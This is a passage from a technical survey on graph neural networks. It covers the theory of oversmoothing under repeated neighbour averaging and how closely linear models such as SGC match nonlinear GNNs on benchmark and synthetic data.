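The error falls at first because the unwanted direction disappears from the feature. It then rises because the useful direction has become so small that the penalty prevents the model from scaling it back up. Without a penalty, the error given by the formula would keep falling. Keriven proved the formula only for K = 0 and K = 1 and extrapolated it to more rounds, where it matched his simulations well.

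Averaging can also hurt from the first round. Suppose the direction that determines the labels has variance 1/2 and the other has variance 1. Without a penalty, one round of averaging raises the error from 67% to 82%, because the useful direction shrinks faster than the noise. Strongly linked nodes often have very different labels in this case. Keriven regards it as a toy example of heterophily. If both directions have the same variance, averaging changes only the scale.

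### Why the classes outlast the noise

Keriven's second theorem covers two classes whose positions follow Gaussian distributions centred at +m and −m, with variance 1 in every direction. Some finite number of rounds again works better than either no averaging or unlimited averaging, provided that the graph is large, the constant in the link weights is small, the centres are far enough apart and the observed features retain some of the difference between the centres.

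Link weights fall quickly with distance, so a node in the first class averages almost entirely over its own class and gives the most weight to nodes near its own position x. Its new position is about (x + m)/2, halfway between x and the class centre m. Each round halves the spread within each class but hardly moves the centres, because the links between the classes are weak. The theorem's error term for these links is of order exp(−‖m‖²/4), or about 0.02 if each centre is at a distance of 4 from the origin.

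Suppose the observed feature has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Before averaging, its sign gives the right class for 84% of nodes. After one round, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the sign is right for 98%. Averaging also draws the class means together through the weak links between the classes, but much more slowly. The class pattern changes only across these weak links, so it is smooth and its eigenvalue under averaging is close to 1. Differences within a class have smaller eigenvalues, so they shrink faster.

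Keriven acknowledges that this is an easy problem, because when the centres are far apart, a clustering method could find the classes from the graph alone. His proofs also require the number of nodes to grow exponentially with the number of hidden dimensions, and he shows that a best K exists but doesn't give its value. On Cora and Citeseer, he plotted the features after 0, 10 and 500 rounds. Papers of the same class first moved together, and later all papers collapsed to a single point. The error of ridge regression fell and then rose, as in the theory.

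### Counting the rounds in a random graph

*A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) estimates the best number of rounds on the CSBM. Its model takes plain means over neighbours, without self-loops, and its main calculation uses a single feature. More rounds bring the two classes closer together (mixing) but also reduce the random differences within each class (denoising). Accuracy falls once mixing outpaces denoising.

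Mixing continues at a constant rate. After K rounds, the distance between the class means is about (2h − 1)^K times the original.

Denoising is faster at first but eventually levels off. Each round divides the noise variance by roughly the average degree D, as long as it reaches new nodes. But a mean over N nodes cannot have a variance below s²/N, where s² is the variance of the original noise. Once a node's average covers the whole graph, further rounds remove almost no more noise.

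With N = 10,000, D = 100 and h = 0.8, one round multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 6. After two rounds the signal has fallen to 0.36 of its original size and the noise to about 0.018, so the ratio is about 20 times the original. It is about the same after three rounds, because the noise has nearly reached its floor of 0.01 while the signal still loses 40% in every round. The ratio falls to about 13 times the original after four rounds, and after ten it is lower than without any averaging.

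The turning point is close to the diameter of the graph, the largest number of links between any two nodes. Random graphs have small diameters because the number of nodes within reach grows exponentially with the number of links. Wu, Chen and colleagues show that denoising saturates after a number of rounds of order

log N / log(log N)

if every link probability is well above (log N)/N. For a million nodes they put this expression at about 8. That value comes from base-10 logarithms, and natural logarithms give about 5. Since the result leaves out a constant factor, neither number is a precise forecast. It does explain why the best depth hardly increases with the size of the graph.

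More detailed bounds on the signal and the noise give a range for the best number of rounds, K, on a particular graph. In experiments with 2,000 nodes, this range agreed well with the K that worked best, and graphs with stronger communities could go through more rounds before performance suffered.

The theory makes deep averaging look worse than it needs to because it assumes a fixed classification boundary halfway between the original class means. After many rounds, most of the remaining noise is a shift common to all nodes, which a classifier with a learned intercept could cancel. In practice, that classifier would still have to detect smaller and smaller differences, and the accuracy of the trained classifiers in the experiments did fall with depth.

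### Returning to the original features

A common remedy for oversmoothing is to mix some of the original features back in after every round. Personalised PageRank, which PPNP and its approximate version APPNP use, does this with a fixed share α. On the CSBM, the distance between the class means then never falls below

α / (1 − (1 − α)(2h − 1))

times its original value. For α = 0.1 and h = 0.8 this is 0.22, however many rounds follow.

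But mixing the original features back in also brings back their noise. In the example with 10,000 nodes, a tenth of each node's own noise always remains, so the signal-to-noise ratio is only about twice as high as without averaging, compared with about 20 times as high after two plain rounds. Wu, Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their experiments with α = 0.1. APPNP was more stable than plain averaging at large depths, but its best accuracy was lower on larger graphs and graphs with stronger communities.

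### Separating time from steps

SGC has only one setting, K, that controls both how far the features spread and how finely the model carries out the spreading. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting the Diffusion Process in Linear Graph Convolutional Networks*, separate the two. They start from the heat equation on a graph,

dX/dt = −LX,

in which features flow along links as heat flows through metal. The simplest way to solve it on a computer is to take small steps of length Δt, each of which replaces X by

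(1 − Δt) X + Δt SX.

With Δt = 1 this is one round of SGC. K rounds of SGC are therefore a crude simulation of heat flow up to time K. Wang and colleagues' model, Decoupled Graph Convolution (DGC), chooses the total time T and the number of steps K separately, so that each step has length T/K. A pattern with Laplacian eigenvalue ℓ is then multiplied by

(1 − Tℓ/K)^K,

which approaches exp(−Tℓ) as K grows. On the path with T = 2, two steps turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.42, 0.34, 0.17), while very many small steps give (0.49, 0.32, 0.12). A thousand steps no longer mean a thousand times as much smoothing. The training is unchanged, since the model still fits one linear classifier to features that it has averaged in advance.

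Wang and colleagues support the design with three theorems. The first is the familiar result that all patterns with ℓ > 0 vanish as T grows. The second bounds the error from taking steps of finite length. For fixed T the bound shrinks as K increases, but for SGC, where T = K, it grows exponentially. The error itself need not grow. On the path, SGC and exact heat flow have the same limit, so the difference between them vanishes for large K.

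The third theorem assumes that the observed features are the result of running the heat equation backwards from clean features for a time T*. Running it forwards for the same time then recovers the clean features, so T = T* minimises the bound on the prediction error. This is a reason to tune T, but the theorem assumes that diffusion is the right way to remove the noise.

The best T was 5.3 on Cora, 6.0 on Pubmed (another citation network) and about 2.7 on Reddit, a network of online posts. With T = 5.3, DGC's accuracy on Cora held up even at 1,000 steps, whereas SGC failed badly with many steps. Accuracy was lower at T = 1, which smoothed too little, and at T = 10, which smoothed too much. On the standard splits, accuracy rose from 81.0% with SGC to 83.3% with DGC on Cora, from 71.9% to 73.3% on Citeseer and from 78.9% to 80.3% on Pubmed.

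The Cora test set has 1,000 papers, so the gain there is 23 papers. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0 over ten runs, but training is convex and every run used the same split, so the standard deviation does not measure how the gain varies between splits.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from finer steps. SGC usually runs for two rounds, so the comparison changes both the total time and the step length. With the total time fixed, more steps improved accuracy on Cora, but very few steps are an unfair baseline. Two steps of length 2.65 would reach T = 5.3, but they would multiply Cora's roughest patterns by about nine instead of damping them. The advantage of a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which solves the equation more accurately, disappeared as the number of steps grew. Solving the equation exactly therefore seems less important than choosing T well and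 keeping the steps short enough to be stable.

### Many rounds but one trained layer

Duranthon and Zdeborová calculated what additional rounds do to test accuracy when the classifier has to learn its weights from a limited number of labels. Their scores are

(A′ + c₁I)(A′ + c₂I) ⋯ (A′ + c_K I) X w,

where A′ is a centred and rescaled adjacency matrix. Each factor is one round, in which a node adds c times its current representation to the sum over its neighbours. In a deep network this is a residual connection, and here it is the same as the self-loop weight of the previous section. They call K the depth, but the only trained part is the vector w, which has F entries for any K. Greater depth therefore means more averaging and no additional learned layers.

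The replica method extends to any fixed number of rounds K. The calculation then includes the correlations between the representations after different rounds, so several of the summary numbers become K × K matrices. With squared error, no residual connections and a very strong penalty, the solution is explicit. In the previous section's example with λ = 1.5, μ = 3, γ = 4 and 10% of nodes labelled, a second round raises accuracy from 79% to 85% and a third raises it to 87%. Accuracy levels off there, well below the optimum of about 99%.

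The limit of 87% has a simple interpretation. After many rounds, the leading eigenvector of A′ dominates all others, and the scores become a multiple of it for almost any w. The model then does the same as principal component analysis (PCA) of the graph, which ignores the features and classifies nodes by the signs of this eigenvector. Its accuracy is

Φ(√(λ² − 1)) for λ > 1, and 50% for λ ≤ 1,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the graph signal is weak, extra rounds are harmful. For λ = 0.7 and μ = 1, accuracy falls from 55.2% after one round to 54.7% after two and eventually to 50%.

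This is still oversmoothing, since the information in the features disappears, but for λ > 1 the limit is useful. It differs from SGC's limit because of centring, which subtracts the average link probability from every entry of the adjacency matrix. This removes the nearly constant pattern that would otherwise dominate after many rounds. If the graph signal is strong enough, the pattern that then dominates separates the classes. The uninformative limits in Keriven's and Wu, Chen and colleagues' models therefore result partly from how those models normalise the graph.

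### Why the residual connections must grow

A fixed residual connection does not prevent the collapse. If two patterns have eigenvalues 2 and 0 under A′, one round with c = 1 multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1, so after ten rounds the first has grown 59,049 times as much as the second. A larger c reduces the ratio per round, but for any fixed c the total ratio still grows exponentially with K.

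If c instead grows in proportion to K, say c = K/t, the ratio stays finite. For t = 1 and K = 10, the factors are 12 and 10, and ten rounds give a ratio of 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2. As K increases further, the ratio approaches e² = 7.4. Apart from an overall scale, which the classifier can undo, the product of all rounds approaches the matrix exponential

exp(tA′).

Duranthon and Zdeborová call this limit the continuous GCN. Like Wang and colleagues' model, it has a diffusion time, t, that is independent of the number of steps. At t = 0 the classifier uses only the features, and as t grows it approaches PCA of the graph. The best t lies in between when both the features and the graph are informative, and it shrinks as the feature signal grows. On a heterophilic graph the best t is negative, so the diffusion runs backwards and amplifies differences between neighbours.

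In every case Duranthon and Zdeborová examined, accuracy rose with K when t was tuned. It was highest in the continuous limit, though they showed this numerically and did not prove it. About 16 rounds came close to that accuracy unless t was large. They derived the limit for a very strong penalty, which again seemed to be the best choice, and simulations with up to 10,000 nodes agreed with the predicted accuracies.

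### What the second round adds

When the graph signal is strong, the error rate is exp(−aλ²), so a larger a means fewer errors. In the example, a was 0.25 with one round of averaging, compared with 1 for the optimal method. With two or more rounds, a is 1/2, however weak the features are.

Accuracy after the last round is Φ(λq), where q measures how closely the representations that round adds up match the labels, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. With only one round, these representations come straight from the raw features, so they stay noisy however good the graph is, and in the example q² is at most 0.5. With two rounds, the first has already used the graph to reduce their noise, so q approaches 1 as λ grows. A third round cannot improve the rate, although it can still raise accuracy at moderate λ.

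The remaining factor of two comes from the direction of the links. Symmetrising the directed graph, which means combining the two directions, doubles a with one round or two. With two rounds, a reaches 1, the optimal rate. One round on the symmetrised graph would still fall short, so the optimal rate requires both symmetrising and a second round.

This does not improve results on ordinary undirected graphs, where the two directions are the same link and adding them gives no new information. The optimal rate for an undirected graph with signal λ is only 1/2, and two rounds already reach it.

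### How close the continuous limit comes to the optimum

On the symmetrised graph, the continuous GCN was within a few percentage points of the Bayes-optimal accuracy for most parameters Duranthon and Zdeborová tried. Most of the gap after one round therefore came from too little averaging and from ignoring one direction of the links, not from the missing nonlinearity, even though the optimal algorithm is nonlinear.

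A large gap between the linear model and the optimal algorithm remains when the graph signal is weak and the feature signal is strong. If μ²/γ exceeds 1, a suitable method can find clusters in the features without any labels, and the optimal algorithm does this using the features of all nodes. The linear model learns its weights only from the labelled nodes. It can extract the leading pattern of the graph with more rounds of averaging, but it has no equivalent operation for the features, and more rounds do not help when the graph is nearly random.

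The near-optimal results also depend on how t was chosen. Duranthon and Zdeborová picked the t with the highest predicted accuracy, whereas a practitioner would have to choose it using a limited number of validation labels. All K rounds are fixed, so the results do not show that a network with K trained layers would benefit from the same depth. Such a network can also fail because its weights are hard to train.

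## How close do linear models come to nonlinear networks on real data?

A linear model came within a few percentage points of the best possible accuracy on the CSBM after enough rounds of averaging. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy on real data, so researchers compare linear models with nonlinear networks instead. The two usually score within about one percentage point of each other on small homophilic graphs. The gap is often much wider on large or heterophilic graphs, although some of it may be due to poor tuning of the linear model.

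### The 2019 results

Wu and colleagues, who introduced SGC, tested it on the standard splits of three citation networks. It classified 81.0% of the test papers correctly on Cora, 71.9% on Citeseer and 78.9% on Pubmed, while a GCN reached 81.4%, 70.9% and 79.0%. Each test set has 1,000 papers, so the scores differ by 4, 10 and 1 papers. They suggested that SGC did better on Citeseer because it has fewer parameters and overfits less.

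On Reddit, a network of 233,000 posts with 152,000 training labels, SGC scored 94.9%. That was ahead of two GCN variants that save memory by sampling neighbours (93.0% and 93.7%), about level with GraphSAGE (95.0%) and behind an attention network called GaAN (96.4%). The ordinary GCN ran out of memory, so it could not be compared directly with SGC on this dataset.

The difference in training time was much larger than the difference in accuracy. On Reddit, fitting SGC's weights took two steps of a standard optimiser, and SGC trained up to a hundred times faster than networks designed for speed. On five text-classification tasks, where documents and words are the nodes, SGC's accuracy was within 0.6 points of a GCN's and it trained up to 84 times faster, taking 3 seconds instead of 252 on one task.

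The same paper reports two clear failures, both in predicting a property of a whole graph. Wu and colleagues replaced the GCN inside a larger graph classifier with SGC and got 71.0% on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, and 76.2% on COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks. These results were similar to the GCN version's but far behind those of GIN, a GNN that can distinguish more graphs. On QM8, a dataset of quantum-chemical properties of molecules, SGC's mean absolute error was 0.03, compared with 0.01 for two more elaborate spectral networks.

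These failures are poor evidence about the effect of the ReLU itself. On graph classification, the GCN had ReLUs and did no better than SGC, so GIN's advantage must come at least partly from its other differences from a GCN. GIN was also the weaker model on Cora, with 77.6% accuracy.

### Closed-form models in 2026

*Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning* (Gaur and Sharma, 2026) gives the most extensive recent comparison. Gaur and Sharma fitted models to 14 benchmarks by solving linear equations, without gradient descent. They used a method built on SGC and ridge regression for graphs with adjusted homophily of at least 0.2, and a nonlinear kernel method for the rest.

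Even the first group is not entirely linear, because it uses whichever of several variants performed best on each dataset's validation set. For Amazon-Photo, a network of products, the best variant used 5,000 random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the inputs. For ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, it was also a kernel method. That leaves six datasets where the best variant has no learned or random nonlinearity. The table compares them with three networks that Gaur and Sharma trained using recipes published by Luo, Shi and Wu in 2024, which tune depth, width, normalisation and other settings for each dataset.

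| Dataset | Linear model | Tuned GCN | Tuned GraphSAGE | Tuned GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.0 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Citeseer | 73.7 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| Pubmed | 80.7 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 80.3 |
| WikiCS | 79.9 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Coauthor-CS | 96.0 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 96.7 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

The linear model beat the GCN on Citeseer and trailed it by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on the other five datasets. This is close for a model that takes under 30 seconds to fit, including the search over settings. But when accuracy is high, even a small gap can mean a large relative difference in the number of errors. On Coauthor-Physics, the linear model misclassified 3.3% of the test nodes and the GCN misclassified 2.5%, so the linear model made about a third more errors.

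Two of the scores also came from extended versions of SGC. On Citeseer, the model kept the results of successive rounds of averaging as separate inputs. On Coauthor-CS, it used Correct-and-Smooth, which spreads the errors on labelled nodes along the links to correct the other predictions, then smooths the result. Without Correct-and-Smooth, SGC with ridge regression scored 94.7% on Coauthor-CS.

Gaur and Sharma also claim that their models match or beat the best plain two-layer network on all nine datasets where they compare the two. For six of the nine, the two-layer scores come from a 2018 study that used random splits with 20 labels per class. When Gaur and Sharma ran their method on five splits of that kind, most of its lead disappeared. It fell behind the 2018 scores by 0.2 to 1.9 points on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Amazon-Photo, and stayed ahead by 0.5 and 0.8 points on the two coauthor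 networks. The linear model and a plain two-layer network therefore seem about equally good on these graphs.

### The kernel model for heterophilic graphs

The second method repeats three steps. It averages the current features over neighbours, uses ridge regression to predict the labels from them, and appends these predictions to each node's features. After several rounds it applies kernel ridge regression, which replaces the inner products in the ridge formula by

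exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / (2σ²)),

where h_i and h_j are the final features of two nodes. Each prediction is then a weighted sum of bumps centred on the labelled nodes, so it can follow curved class boundaries. The starting features are also partly nonlinear, since they include the variance of each feature among a node's neighbours.

This model came within 1.7 points of a tuned GCN on three of five heterophilic datasets: Amazon-Ratings (53.4 against 54.2), Tolokers (84.6 against 86.2) and Questions (78.2 against 78.3). It fell well short on Minesweeper (90.6 against 97.9) and Roman-empire (83.0 against 91.5). Scores for Amazon-Ratings and Roman-empire are accuracies in percent. The other three are ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive node above a random negative one, also in percent.

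We can't tell from this how a linear model would do on these graphs. Gaur and Sharma give two contradictory ranges for the points lost by using their SGC-based method instead, 1.5 to 3 on four of the datasets and 7 to 11 on all five.

They attribute the two large gaps to depth, because a two-layer GraphSAGE also trails its deep version by 7 to 8 points on Minesweeper and Roman-empire. But the deep versions also add batch normalisation and residual connections, so they differ in more than depth. Their kernel model also used nine rounds on Minesweeper and six on Roman-empire, so it is not shallow. On Roman-empire, the type of layer mattered even more than depth. A two-layer GCN scored 59.3%, while a two-layer GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', scored 83.7%.

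A closed-form model allows exact data deletion, a practical advantage that can outweigh a percentage point of accuracy. If someone asks for their data to be deleted, solving the equations again without those data gives exactly the same weights as retraining would. With K rounds of averaging, the deletion changes the averaged features only of nodes within K links of the deleted data, so the update can skip all other nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, such an update took about 2 milliseconds.

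### Larger graphs

Before the 2026 study, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs*, compared linear models and trained networks on 31 datasets. They fitted the linear models by least squares without a penalty. Their results include models that ignore the links, which helps to separate the value of the graph from the value of the nonlinearity (accuracy in percent):

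| Dataset | Linear, no graph | Neural network, no graph | Linear, two rounds | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52.8 | 48.4 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| Wisconsin | 80.0 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 37.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 46.8 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 71.7 |
| ogbn-products | 42.1 | 61.1 | 62.9 | 75.8 |
| Average of all 31 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 64.4 | 66.6 |

The gap between the linear model with two rounds and the GCN averages 2.1 points, but the gap is 12 points on ogbn-arxiv and 13 on ogbn-products, a large network of products. On both graphs, the neural network was well ahead of the linear model even when neither used the links. Much of the benefit of nonlinearity there therefore seems to come from processing the features rather than from anything specific to graphs.

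The amount of data probably explains why this does not happen on Cora. The training set of ogbn-arxiv has 90,941 labelled papers and 128 features, or about 700 labels per feature. With so many labels, a linear model can estimate its weights precisely, and its remaining error comes mostly from patterns it cannot represent. Cora has ten times as many features as labels in the standard split, so a more flexible model has little data from which to learn those patterns.

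The comparison was unequal because Zhao and colleagues tuned the networks on validation data but did not tune the linear models. A ridge penalty would hardly matter with 700 labels per feature, but a different loss or number of rounds might. Tuning did not close the gap on ogbn-proteins, a network of 132,534 proteins with only eight features per node. Gaur and Sharma's SGC-based method reached a ROC-AUC of 71.2, compared with 77.3 for a tuned GCN and 85.0 for a tuned GAT.

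Zhao and colleagues' own model, GraphAny, combines five linear models: one that ignores the graph, two that average over neighbours and two that emphasise differences between neighbours. A small network weights the five models for each node according to how much their predictions differ. After training on a single graph with 120 labels, GraphAny averaged 67.3% over the 31 datasets, slightly more than GCNs trained separately on each. However, it reached only 57.8% on ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network. Weighting the linear models for each node therefore closed the average gap with GCNs, but it could not replace the nonlinear processing of features that ogbn-arxiv seems to need.

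*Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (2026) trains a network on synthetic graphs, including ones from the CSBM, and applies it to real graphs without further training. The network outperformed closed-form SGC, which served as a baseline, throughout the comparison.

### Changing only the nonlinearity

A GCN differs from SGC in more than its ReLUs, because it also has more weights and trains differently. A cleaner test comes from *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, which uses a propagation step without any learned weights. Each node repeatedly takes the value

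f(α · own input + (1 − α) · weighted average over neighbours)

until the values stop changing. A small neural network then classifies the nodes. In the linear version f leaves its argument unchanged, and in the others it is some form of the tanh function, which flattens out large values. All versions had the same splits and the same range of settings to search.

The best nonlinear version raised accuracy from 70.8% to 81.8% on Wisconsin, from 68.8% to 77.4% on Texas, from 66.3% to 70.7% on Citeseer and from 79.8% to 83.3% on Cora. Picking the best of several functions after seeing the results favours the nonlinear side, but one function, 2 tanh(x/2), beat the linear version on all nine datasets, by 3 points on average. The gains on Squirrel and Chameleon were only 0.1 and 1.0 points, and duplicate nodes affect the scores on both. Shifting the tanh sideways by 1.2 gave the best result on Wisconsin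 but cut accuracy on Cora to 52.8%.

Two details limit what one can conclude about SGC. First, the final classifier is a neural network in every version, so the test compares a partly linear model with a fully nonlinear one. Second, the classifier receives each node's values both before and after f. These are identical in the linear version, so only the nonlinear versions give the classifier two different sets of inputs.

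On ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products, the linear and nonlinear propagation steps were about equally accurate in a version of the test where links arrive over time. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results. If the features in large graphs mainly need nonlinear processing, the final classifier can provide it and the averaging can stay linear.

### Molecules

There is little recent evidence on molecules. *GraphMinNet* (2025) replaced two linear maps inside a larger network with small nonlinear ones. The score fell from 80.9 to 79.8 on Molhiv, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, and from 0.72 to 0.65 on Peptides-func, where the task is to predict the functions of peptides. The paper suggests overfitting as the cause. Since the rest of the network stayed the same, the experiment shows that an extra nonlinearity in a given place can hurt, but not that a linear GNN would do well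 on molecules. SGC's failure on QM8 remains more direct evidence on that question.

### What a fair comparison needs

Reported scores for the same model vary so widely that they can support almost any conclusion about how linear and nonlinear networks compare. On Cora, different studies report an accuracy of 78.2%, 81.0%, 84.0% or 87.5% for SGC or its least-squares version. The 87.5% figure comes from *Graph as a Feature* (Delarue, Bonald and Viard, 2024), which tests GNNs and simpler models on 13 datasets.

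A fair comparison requires tuning the linear and nonlinear models with equal effort. In Delarue and colleagues' tests on ogbn-arxiv, SGC scored 38.6%, a GCN 61.2%, and logistic regression on the raw features 54.6%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that averaging neighbours' features lowered accuracy by 16 points on a homophilic graph. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on the same graph, averaging raised accuracy by 13 points, so the low SGC score probably reflects poor settings or incomplete training. Delarue and colleagues' GCN also scored about 10 points less than in other studies. Weak tuning of the nonlinear model can also favour the linear one. On Roman-empire, Gaur and Sharma's kernel model beats a plain two-layer GCN by 24 points but loses to a tuned deep one by 8.

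The models also have to be compared on the same splits. Gaur and Sharma report that their method beats Correct-and-Smooth alone by 8.2 points on Cora, but they appear to have compared their score on one split with Correct-and-Smooth's average over five others. On those five, SGC with ridge regression scored 80.8% and Correct-and-Smooth 75.8%, a lead of 5 points. Delarue and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same cross-validation folds and repeating each run three times.

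When two models share the same splits, one can also compare them more precisely by counting the nodes that only one of them classifies correctly. If there are 100 such nodes in a test set of 1,000, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point. The 0.4-point difference between SGC and the GCN on Cora would then be well within sampling error.

How the features are prepared also affects the results. On ogbn-arxiv, Gaur and Sharma's kernel model scored 67.7% on the features as supplied and 71.8% after rescaling them using all nodes. If only one of the models being compared gets such a step, the difference in scores reflects the preparation as well as the models.

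A comparison of linear and nonlinear GNNs also needs a baseline that ignores the links. On Wisconsin, Delarue and colleagues measured 43.5% for SGC and 41.5% for a GCN, but logistic regression without the graph scored 87.1%. The similar scores of the two GNNs therefore show only that averaging over neighbours hurt both. The graph-free baseline also beat the GCN on Actor and Cornell, which fits the earlier finding that common benchmarks can skew judgments about GNNs.

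Like the alternative to averaging that Ayday and colleagues tested, the model proposed by Delarue and colleagues takes the links and the raw features as separate inputs, but it is plain logistic regression and therefore linear. It had the best average rank over the 13 datasets and scored 67.7% on ogbn-arxiv. A poor result for SGC may therefore reflect how it uses the graph, and a different linear model may do much better.

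### Equal accuracy can hide different behaviour

Suppose a linear and a nonlinear model each classify 81% of 1,000 nodes correctly. They may misclassify the same 190 nodes or entirely different ones, in which case exactly one model is right on 380 nodes. Accuracy is the same in both cases, and most published comparisons report only accuracy.

How a linear model compares with a nonlinear one can depend on depth. *Resolving Oversmoothing with Opinion Dissensus* (2025) tested linear and nonlinear versions of a GNN modelled on how people form opinions. On Cora, the linear version's accuracy fell from 81.9% with two layers to 75.4% with 128, while the tanh version's rose from 75.0% to 82.2%. Versions with softsign and arctan, two functions shaped much like tanh, also scored above 81% with 128 layers. At that depth, the ReLU version reached only 71.2%, less than the linear one, and the version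 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, only 26.3%.

Even a perfect match during training can mean little, as one can see from graph auto-encoders, which represent each node by d numbers and predict a link between nodes with similar representations. Klepper and von Luxburg (2022), in *Relating graph auto-encoders to linear models*, compared a linear version with one based on a two-layer GCN. The GCN computes the representations

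S ReLU(S X W₁) W₂.

Everything to the right of the first S is a matrix with N rows and d columns. A linear model that computes SV, where V can be any N × d matrix, produces the same representations and training loss when V equals that matrix. But V has separate weights for every node, so the linear model can match the network by memorising its output. This does not guarantee good predictions for links missing from the training data.

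Klepper and von Luxburg also extend the result to linear models that use node features, SXW. The proof assumes that the loss stays the same under any rotation that mixes different nodes' representations. This is false for their loss, because even swapping two nodes' representations changes which links the model predicts. Their experiments, which do not depend on this proof, showed that the linear model could outperform the nonlinear one on test data when given suitable features. They concluded that the features were more useful than the ReLU for restricting what the model can learn.

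### When the features already do the nonlinear work

A nonlinear network may have no advantage over a linear model if the input features already include the nonlinear function that the task requires. Suppose that nodes belong to class +1 if a measurement x is far from zero in either direction, and to class −1 otherwise. A linear classifier on x has only one threshold, so it gets one side wrong. With x² as an input, one threshold is enough, and the linear classifier does as well as a ReLU network.

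Gaur and Sharma found a similar pattern on Amazon-Photo, where SGC with ridge regression scored 94.0%. The version with several rounds of averaging and random cosines, which also ended with ridge regression, scored 96.3%, close to the tuned GCN's 96.5%.

Two of SGC's successes in 2019 also relied on nonlinear components. For extracting relations from sentences, Wu and colleagues placed SGC after a recurrent network that processed the text first. This model scored 67.0%, compared with 66.4% for the version with a GCN. For recognising image categories without any training pictures of them, they found SGC needed a neural network in front of it to transform the word vectors. Both results show that the graph layers could do without a nonlinearity, but not that the whole task could.

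The nonlinear part can also come after the averaging. In Gaur and Sharma's kernel model, adding a tanh or a similar function between rounds of averaging improved the best score by at most 0.1 points on four heterophilic datasets. The final kernel was nonlinear in every case, which may be why the earlier functions added so little. *Relation-Aware Graph Foundation Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a pretrained GNN, whose average score was 83.46 with linear layers, 83.49 with ReLUs and 83.98 with GELUs. But a separate network with most of the model's 177 million parameters generates the weights of those layers, so even the version with linear layers has little in common with SGC.

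## What can a nonlinear network compute that a linear one cannot?

In the CSBM, the two classes have different average features, so a linear classifier can learn something about a node's class from the sum of its neighbours' features. This stops working when the class depends on how two features combine.

### Four corners

Suppose each node has two features that place it at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and its class is the sign of their product. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to class +1 and the other two to class −1. This is the XOR problem, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". No straight line separates the classes, and the best line classifies three of the four points correctly.

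Averaging over neighbours makes matters worse because both classes have average features (0, 0), so a node with many neighbours ends up with features close to (0, 0), whatever its class. A nonlinear step before the averaging prevents this. For example, |x₁ + x₂| equals 2 in class +1 and 0 in class −1, and a network can compute it with two ReLUs because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If 80% of a node's neighbours share its class, the average of |x₁ + x₂| over the neighbours is 1.6 for nodes in class +1 and 0.4 for nodes in class −1.

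The order also matters when the features are noisy. Suppose both features have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and each node has 10 neighbours, 8 of them in its own class. The best classifier that uses only a node's own features is right 73% of the time. A classifier that averages |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| over the neighbours is right about 89% of the time. One that averages the raw features is right about 60% of the time, even with the best nonlinear function after the averaging. The averages for class +1 scatter slightly more along one diagonal and those for class −1 along the other, and this difference doesn't become clearer with more neighbours.

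### How much closer the corners can be

Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2022), in *Effects of Graph Convolutions in Multi-layer Networks*, combined XOR features with the random links of the CSBM. They asked how far apart adjacent corners must be for a network with ReLUs to classify all N nodes correctly. Let Δ be this distance, s the standard deviation of the noise, and p and q the link probabilities within and between classes. Apart from constants, these distances are enough:

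- Without the graph, Δ must be well above s√(log N). If Δ is only a fixed multiple of s, every classifier gets a constant fraction of the nodes wrong.
- With one round of averaging after the first layer, s√(log N)/(N(p + q))^(1/4) is enough, provided that p and q are at least of order (log N)²/N.
- With two rounds, s√(log N)/N^(1/4) is enough, but p and q must be at least of order (log N)/√N.

In the XOR model, averaging over 100 links allows the corners to be only about three times closer together (the fourth root of 100), compared with ten times when the class means differ. The gain is smaller because the nonlinear step weakens a faint signal. When the corners are close together, the average of |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| is proportional to Δ²/s, so halving the distance leaves a quarter of the signal. Averaging over D neighbours reduces the noise to about s/√D. The signal therefore exceeds the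 noise once Δ² is greater than about s²/√D, or equivalently once Δ is greater than about s/D^(1/4).

A second round helps most on moderately sparse graphs. On a very dense graph, a single round already reaches a large share of the nodes. When p is close to q, a second round can hurt because it dilutes the class signal again. In this case, the networks in the synthetic-data experiments did worse with two rounds than with one.

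The theorems give only a lower bound on the improvement, and they concern networks whose weights Baranwal and colleagues chose by hand. They do not show that training finds these weights, although in experiments on graphs of 400 nodes, the trained networks followed the predicted thresholds.

### Where to put the averaging

In a three-layer network, it makes no difference whether the averaging takes place in the second layer, in the third, or once in each. The hand-built network has another pair of ReLUs between these layers, but their effects cancel because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. After its first layer, the network is therefore a linear GNN working on better features. Trained networks also performed about equally well with either placement, but accuracy stayed low with averaging in the first layer, even when the corners were far apart.

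On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the number of rounds of averaging again mattered more than their position, and two rounds were better than one. Networks that did all their averaging in the first layer were less accurate than those that averaged later, but they did not fail as they do on XOR data. This suggests that the classes in these citation networks differ in their average features, which would help explain why SGC does well on them. On ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products, a third round improved results only a little further.

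### Why a neighbour's evidence should saturate

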